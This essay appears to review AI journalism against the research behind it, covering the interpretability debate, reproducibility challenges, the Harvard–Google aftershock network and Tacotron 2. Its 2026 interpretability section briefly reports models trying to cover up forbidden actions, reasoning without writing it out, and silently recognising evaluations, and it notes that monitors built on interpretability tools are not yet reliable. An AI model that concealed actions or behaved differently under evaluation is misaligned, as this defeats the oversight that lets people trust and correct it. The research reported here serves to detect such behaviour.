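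Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had made a similar argument to Motherboard. He said that people trust each other without understanding each other "in fine detail". He thought the same was true of large organisations, which nobody fully controls, but added that people sometimes never trust them completely and guard against them. This is a significant concession. A bank can employ cashiers without understanding their brains, but it still checks their work by counting the money at the end of the day.

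LeCun argued against requiring interpretability, and compared AI to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Regulators approve a drug because it has done well in a series of trials, which stop early if too many patients die. LeCun preferred a model that predicts well to one that is easy to explain, and thought the safety of either depended on careful testing.

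Caruana replied that some faults stay hidden in testing unless people can read the model. His example came from a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The extra care saved many of them, which made asthma appear to lower the risk in the hospital records. A program that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The usual test, on records set aside from the same hospitals, would not have caught the problem because those records contain the same pattern. The researchers noticed it because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had produced the pattern as a readable rule.

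The pneumonia case is a stronger objection to ordinary machine-learning tests than to LeCun's drug trials. A trial in which the program decided who went home would have exposed the fault, but patients might have died. The need for an explanation therefore depends a good deal on how harmful or expensive a proper test would be. A program that plays Go can play millions of games with almost no harm or expense. Wagstaff's argument is strong for Mars orbiters, because nobody can crash a series of them to see how often a program fails. It is weaker for her picture sorter, because scientists could look through a random sample of the rejected images without knowing how the program works.

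Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who was on the panel with Wallach and Wagstaff, criticised both camps in a paper for the symposium, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017). He answered the comparison with people by pointing out that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. Such explanations can be incomplete or dishonest, but they draw on knowledge of how the world works. He doubted that those who dismiss human explanations live by that view and never ask others for their reasons.

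He criticized the advocates just as strongly, because he thought they used "interpretable" in several senses without choosing one. Some meant that a model was simple, others that each of its weights had an obvious meaning, that raising a given input always moved its output in the same direction, or that it came with a post-hoc explanation. A linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, is simple but does not show what in the world its predictions depend on, whereas a human decision-maker is not simple but can usually say what a decision depended on.

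Lipton also thought that critics blamed neural networks for faults shared by all programs that learn from data. A linear model can't distinguish essential correlations from accidental ones either, so a much simpler program trained on the same photographs might also have associated dumbbells with arms. Complexity, the cause given in Gershgorn's headline, is only part of the problem. No explanation technique will give borrowers a decision-maker that understands what a loan is, if that is what they want.

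He proposed finding out what doctors, lenders and others want, which he believed few researchers had done. Wallach's approach partly solves the problem, because an experiment can measure whether an explanation helps a particular person with a particular task, even if researchers never agree on a definition. Someone still has to choose the task, and the people in Lipton's examples would disagree about which one to choose.

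### Interpretability research in 2026

Nine years later, researchers still cannot fully explain how a large network reaches its outputs, and two leading teams no longer have that as their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic on 3 December 2026. His team had tried to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but found a complete account difficult to produce. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

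Part of the reason is that the models have changed. Many language models write out their reasoning, which people can check for signs of trouble, but Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Someone who reads only the text may therefore miss important reasoning. Anthropic also has more bad behaviour to investigate, including models trying to cover up forbidden actions.

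*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial tool for translating a model's internal activity into English. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first takes a list of numbers from inside the original model and generates a description of it. The second estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the model's state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

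The training does not directly reward faithfulness, though. In principle, the two copies could end up with wording that lets the second recover the numbers but misleads a human reader, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

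Some researchers have also returned to studying single neurons, the units in Gershgorn's bark story. Many had stopped because a single neuron often seemed to do unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread such cases. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs count separately, and that only about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a job. His company, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. Even if he is right, a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons that each have a clear job, so his estimate doesn't contradict the SVCCA results.

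In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons in openly available language models, partly by looking at the text that most activated each one, and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had altered to make them forget dangerous information about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Turning off the bark neurons in an image network might likewise hide an association that the rest of the network still contains.

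## Laboratory results, headlines and attempts to repeat the research

In late 2017 Quartz published Gershgorn's article on whether outsiders could repeat the results AI laboratories reported. This question is more basic than why a network makes a decision, since there is little point in explaining a result nobody else can get.

Gershgorn opened with a 2016 survey by the journal Nature, in which more than 70% of some 1,500 scientists said they had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. He argued that money added to the problem in AI, because a more accurate or efficient program could bring a laboratory's parent company millions of dollars in cloud-computing revenue and help it recruit. Laboratories therefore had an incentive to publish record results, "especially ones that might be difficult to replicate". The incentive to publish records is clear, but Gershgorn gave no evidence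 that companies preferred results that were hard to repeat. They had an obvious reason to keep details from competitors, but they also wanted customers for the same technology, and customers would notice if it didn't work.

Gershgorn's main evidence came from Babatunde Olorisade, a doctoral student at Keele University in England, who had analysed 30 papers. Gershgorn called them "AI research papers" and wrote that their authors had largely withheld how they trained and calibrated their algorithms. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Based Studies* (Olorisade, Brereton and Andras, 2017) covered only text mining. The team first tried to reproduce six studies of software that helps researchers sift citations for literature reviews. They used that experience to list the details a reader would need, then checked 30 studies for them. Much was missing, including the data in the form and order the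 researchers had used, the software environment and how randomness was controlled. Randomness matters because a network starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program can end with different scores.

Olorisade and colleagues showed that the reports of the 30 experiments were incomplete, but they did not rerun the experiments to check the results. They presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, which is less selective than the main conference. Olorisade told Gershgorn that large technology companies were holding the field back by withholding data. He may well have been right, but a sample of text-mining studies is weak evidence about Google or DeepMind.

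### Pineau's challenge

The article's main subject was Joelle Pineau, who taught at McGill University and ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. With professors at five other universities, she had assigned students to reproduce papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). She told Gershgorn that a system only its creators can build is a "scientific artifact". It can advance knowledge, but it does not meet the standard of a scientific result. For example, a public win against a Go champion shows that a program can play, but outsiders who cannot rebuild the program cannot check which parts of its design made it strong.

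Gershgorn wrote that the conference had accepted the papers, but according to McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, researchers had only submitted them. The organisers suggested that students post their reports by 15 December 2017, in time for the conference to consider them in its decisions. The mistake matters because a failure to reproduce an accepted paper would mean that peer review had missed something, whereas a submitted paper might have been rejected anyway.

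Students could use the authors' code and repeat only part of a paper, such as the baseline, the older or simpler method that a new one is meant to outperform. The organisers warned that researchers sometimes implement baselines badly or tune them less carefully than their own method, which makes the new method look better than it is. Each student started with about $50 of credit on Google's cloud, which would have covered only a small part of the computing needed to repeat a large laboratory's biggest experiments.

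The organisers also told students not to give a simple pass or fail, so the challenge produced no failure rate. Packt, reporting on a talk by Pineau in December 2018, said 80% of authors changed their paper after feedback from the people who had tested it, though a change could be anything from an added setting to a withdrawn claim. Pineau's slides include a survey of 50 papers from 2018 on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Ninety percent gave all the settings for the new method, but only 60% did so for the baselines. Just over half linked to code, and 5% included tests of statistical significance.

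The challenge ran again for ICLR 2019, and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) took up the idea that year. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) describes the NeurIPS programme, which combined a code-sharing policy, a reproducibility challenge and a checklist for authors. Pineau had told Gershgorn that she expected authors to think more about releasing code, and sharing became more common after NeurIPS introduced the checklist.

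### Half the papers, with some help

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) examined whether sharing makes results easier to reproduce. They started with 30 of the most cited experimental AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight that required data or hardware they could not get. One of the eight was a 2016 paper by David Silver and colleagues, almost certainly the one on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which fits Pineau's idea of an artifact well.

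They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 papers and reproduced half of them, six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), compared with five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). Poor documentation mattered for data, but not much for code as long as some readable code was available.

The gap is large, but with seven papers in one group, a single different outcome would have moved 86% to 71% or 100%. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in general, so the code itself may explain only part of the difference. The "partly" category is also broad. It included one paper with 68 experiments, of which the team completed about eight and confirmed about one. Some of the failures may only have needed more than the 40 hours allowed. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which Edward Raff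 reimplemented the methods of 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%.

Running someone's code is also a limited test, because it can repeat their mistakes along with their results. Gundersen and colleagues were more worried about research on large language models whose makers release neither code nor training data. Outsiders can measure what such a model does but cannot investigate what caused it.

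### A network for locating aftershocks

A reproducible result can still mislead people if the baseline is weak. On 30 August 2018 Quartz published Gershgorn's article on a neural network from Harvard and Google that forecast where an earthquake's aftershocks would strike. He wrote that the team reported "the best way yet" to do this.

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues started from 199 maps of how faults had slipped in 118 earthquakes. They divided the ground around each fault into cubes 5 km on a side, out to 100 km and down to 50 km, and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress at the centre of each cube. The network took the absolute values of the six numbers that describe this change, along with the negatives of those values. It had six layers of 50 units and estimated the probability that the cube had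 at least one aftershock, usually within a year. It had 13,451 adjustable numbers, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

The team trained the network on about three quarters of the earthquakes and tested it on the rest. Gershgorn described the training data as "more than 131,000 earthquakes" and their aftershocks, but 131,000 was the number of pairs of a main earthquake and one of its aftershocks. The network learned from only about 90 main earthquakes.

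For a baseline the team used Coulomb failure stress change, perhaps the most common way to explain where aftershocks happen. It estimates whether an earthquake has pushed a nearby fault closer to slipping:

Coulomb stress change = change in stress along the fault + 0.4 × change in stress pulling its sides apart

They compared the two by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of aftershock cubes a method catches against the share of quiet cubes it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm falls. If you pick one cube with an aftershock and one without at random, the AUC is the chance that the method gives the first a higher score. For example, if two aftershock cubes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two quiet ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

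The network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress. AUC takes no account of how rare aftershocks are, so this gap can make the advance look larger than it was. Fewer than 2% of the cubes in the training data had an aftershock. Of the cubes that the network flagged at its standard threshold, about 6% had aftershocks, compared with 3% for Coulomb stress.

DeVries and colleagues also reported results for simpler formulas on the same test. Two of them, the maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion (which engineers use to predict when metal will deform permanently), each reduce the six stress numbers to one. Both scored about 0.847, achieving almost all of the network's improvement over Coulomb stress. When the team left out the deepest cubes, the formulas scored slightly higher than the network, 0.838 to 0.833. The network did better than the formulas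 in 18 of 20 further runs that used only one slip map per earthquake.

Gershgorn mentioned both formulas but misunderstood their role. He wrote that the network was accurate partly because it used them, and that nobody had previously thought they were correlated with aftershocks. But the network never received either formula. DeVries told the Harvard Gazette (*Examining aftershocks with AI*) that the team had fed it made-up, idealised earthquakes and compared its forecasts with the patterns that different quantities would produce. The formulas accounted for more than 98% of the variation in those forecasts. The connection with aftershocks was not new either, because Meade, DeVries and colleagues had ranked simple stress measures as predictors of aftershocks nine months earlier in *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?* (2017).

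This is better interpretability research than it may sound. Wilson had hoped to extract a rule from his particle-tracking network, and the Harvard team more or less did that with its own. The team's explanation is also easier to test than a sentence about a photograph, because anyone can use a formula to make forecasts and score them. But the formula worked so well that it removed most of the reason for having the network.

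### One neuron and two parameters

Mignan and Broccardo (2019) developed this argument in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*. They reproduced the network's AUC of 0.85, then replaced the network with a single unit. The unit took one stress measure, such as the sum of the absolute values of the six numbers, and had two adjustable parameters instead of 13,451. It matched their copy of the network in both AUC and precision, which was 5.4%.

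They then dropped stress altogether, because nobody measures it directly and calculating it requires assumptions about the rock. Their replacement used only the distance r from the fault rupture and the average slip d, both in metres:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log r + 1.16 log d))

The logarithms are to base 10. After an earthquake with an average slip of one metre, a cube 10 km from the rupture scores 0.71 and one 100 km away scores 0.19. These scores are rankings, not true probabilities, because the training data contained equal numbers of aftershock cubes and quiet ones. The model's AUC was 0.86, a little better than the network's. The model means that aftershocks tend to happen near the fault and that bigger slips cause more of them, which seismologists already knew.

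Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explained why the extra layers had so little information to use. A network that reads handwritten digits takes in 784 pixels at once and can learn shapes from them. The aftershock network processed one cube at a time, described by 12 numbers, without the pattern of neighbouring cubes. He also suspected, though he called this speculation, that Coulomb stress would have scored about 0.85 too if the team had made a different assumption about how much existing stress the earthquake released.

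Brendan Meade, the senior member of the Harvard team, replied in Nature that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper". He had a point, since the paper includes the formulas and their scores. But its abstract compares the network's score of 0.849 only with the 0.583 for Coulomb stress, and presents the network as the source of "improved forecasts". People who read only the abstract would reasonably have concluded that the improvement came from deep learning.

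Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, made a separate complaint in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). He accused the team of data leakage, which happens when information about the test examples gets into the training data. He suspected leakage because the network scored much higher on the test data than on the training data, when programs normally do slightly better on examples they have already seen.

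DeVries and colleagues had assigned each main earthquake to either training or testing, so none could appear in both. Some overlap was still possible, because two large earthquakes close together in place and time can share aftershocks. But an odd test score can also occur because the test set happens to be easy. This one had only about 30 main earthquakes, and scores varied widely between them, with AUCs from 0.765 to 0.956 among three that the team showed. Mignan and Broccardo's result is a further reason to doubt that leakage produced the 0.85, since their two-parameter model scored just as well and could hardly have memorised individual aftershocks.

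Nature told Shah in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction, because the team was mainly interested in insight into the natural world rather than "details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade were blunter, writing that his concerns had no scientific foundation and that they were earthquake scientists who had accomplished their goal, according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). This is a poor answer to a complaint about accuracy, because the insight they claimed depended on the network forecasting well. Shah seems right in his broader point that anyone who uses predictive modelling is responsible for its quality.

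*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) still cites the one-neuron result as a warning against over-engineering. The researchers' own network beat a simple linear model at forecasting weekly earthquake counts, but the advantage disappeared when they let the linear model learn a separate starting level for each area.

### What a reporter could have known that week

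Gershgorn could not have known about the rebuttals, which came out the following year. But the Nature paper already had a figure showing the simple formulas' scores next to the network's. A reporter in the habit of asking what else the researchers had tried could have noticed those scores without knowing any seismology.

Other journalists had already reported reasons for caution when Gershgorn's article ran. *OK computer* (2018), from the news agency AFP, gave the precision figures of 3% and 6%. It also quoted Gregory Beroza, a geophysicist at Stanford University, who thought it might be premature to infer a better physical understanding of aftershocks and pointed out that the stress calculations were very uncertain. Gershgorn gave no scores and quoted no outside expert.

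Gershgorn ended with a strong hedge, citing DeVries's comment to the BBC that the work was "quite far away" from being useful "in any operational sense" and telling readers not to get excited about help arriving tomorrow. But this hedge concerned practical use and didn't qualify the "best way yet" claim, even though the method was barely ahead of formulas its own designers had already studied. Gershgorn was still more restrained than Nature's news staff, whose headline, as Mignan and Broccardo noted, was "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

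### A voice "indistinguishable from humans"

The overstatement in *Google's voice-generating AI is now indistinguishable from humans*, published on 26 December 2017, was mostly in the headline, rather than in the article itself as in the aftershock story. The Google story covered Tacotron 2, a Google system that reads text aloud. One network turns the letters into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each sound frequency is from moment to moment. Another, a version of DeepMind's WaveNet, turns the chart into sound.

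Gershgorn wrote in his second sentence in Quartz that Google claimed "near-human accuracy" and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. He added that the system could imitate only one female voice and would need retraining for any other. These careful statements do not support the headline's word "indistinguishable". Google's engineers had used the milder "human-like" in the title of Shen and Pang (2017), *Tacotron 2*. The World Economic Forum rewrote the headline when it republished the article but kept "indistinguishable".

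Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, had asked listeners to rate speech on a five-point scale. Tacotron 2 averaged 4.53 and professional recordings 4.58, a gap small enough that "near-human" is a fair description. But similar ratings do not mean that people cannot tell the two apart, because listeners might find a synthetic voice pleasant and still recognise it every time. To test the headline, researchers would have to play people both kinds of speech and ask which was the machine.

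The score also proved hard to match elsewhere. In *Flowtron* (2020), researchers who had built and trained their own version of Tacotron 2 reported an average of 3.52, against 4.27 for real speech. That gap is about 15 times the one Google reported. The comparison is not a clean test of Google's system, because the recordings were different, the model had learned several voices and the raters were judging how pleasant the speech was. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) warns that such ratings are only roughly comparable between experiments. The *Flowtron* team was also using its version of Tacotron 2 as the baseline for its own new system, and Pineau's organisers had told students to look for careless work in baselines.
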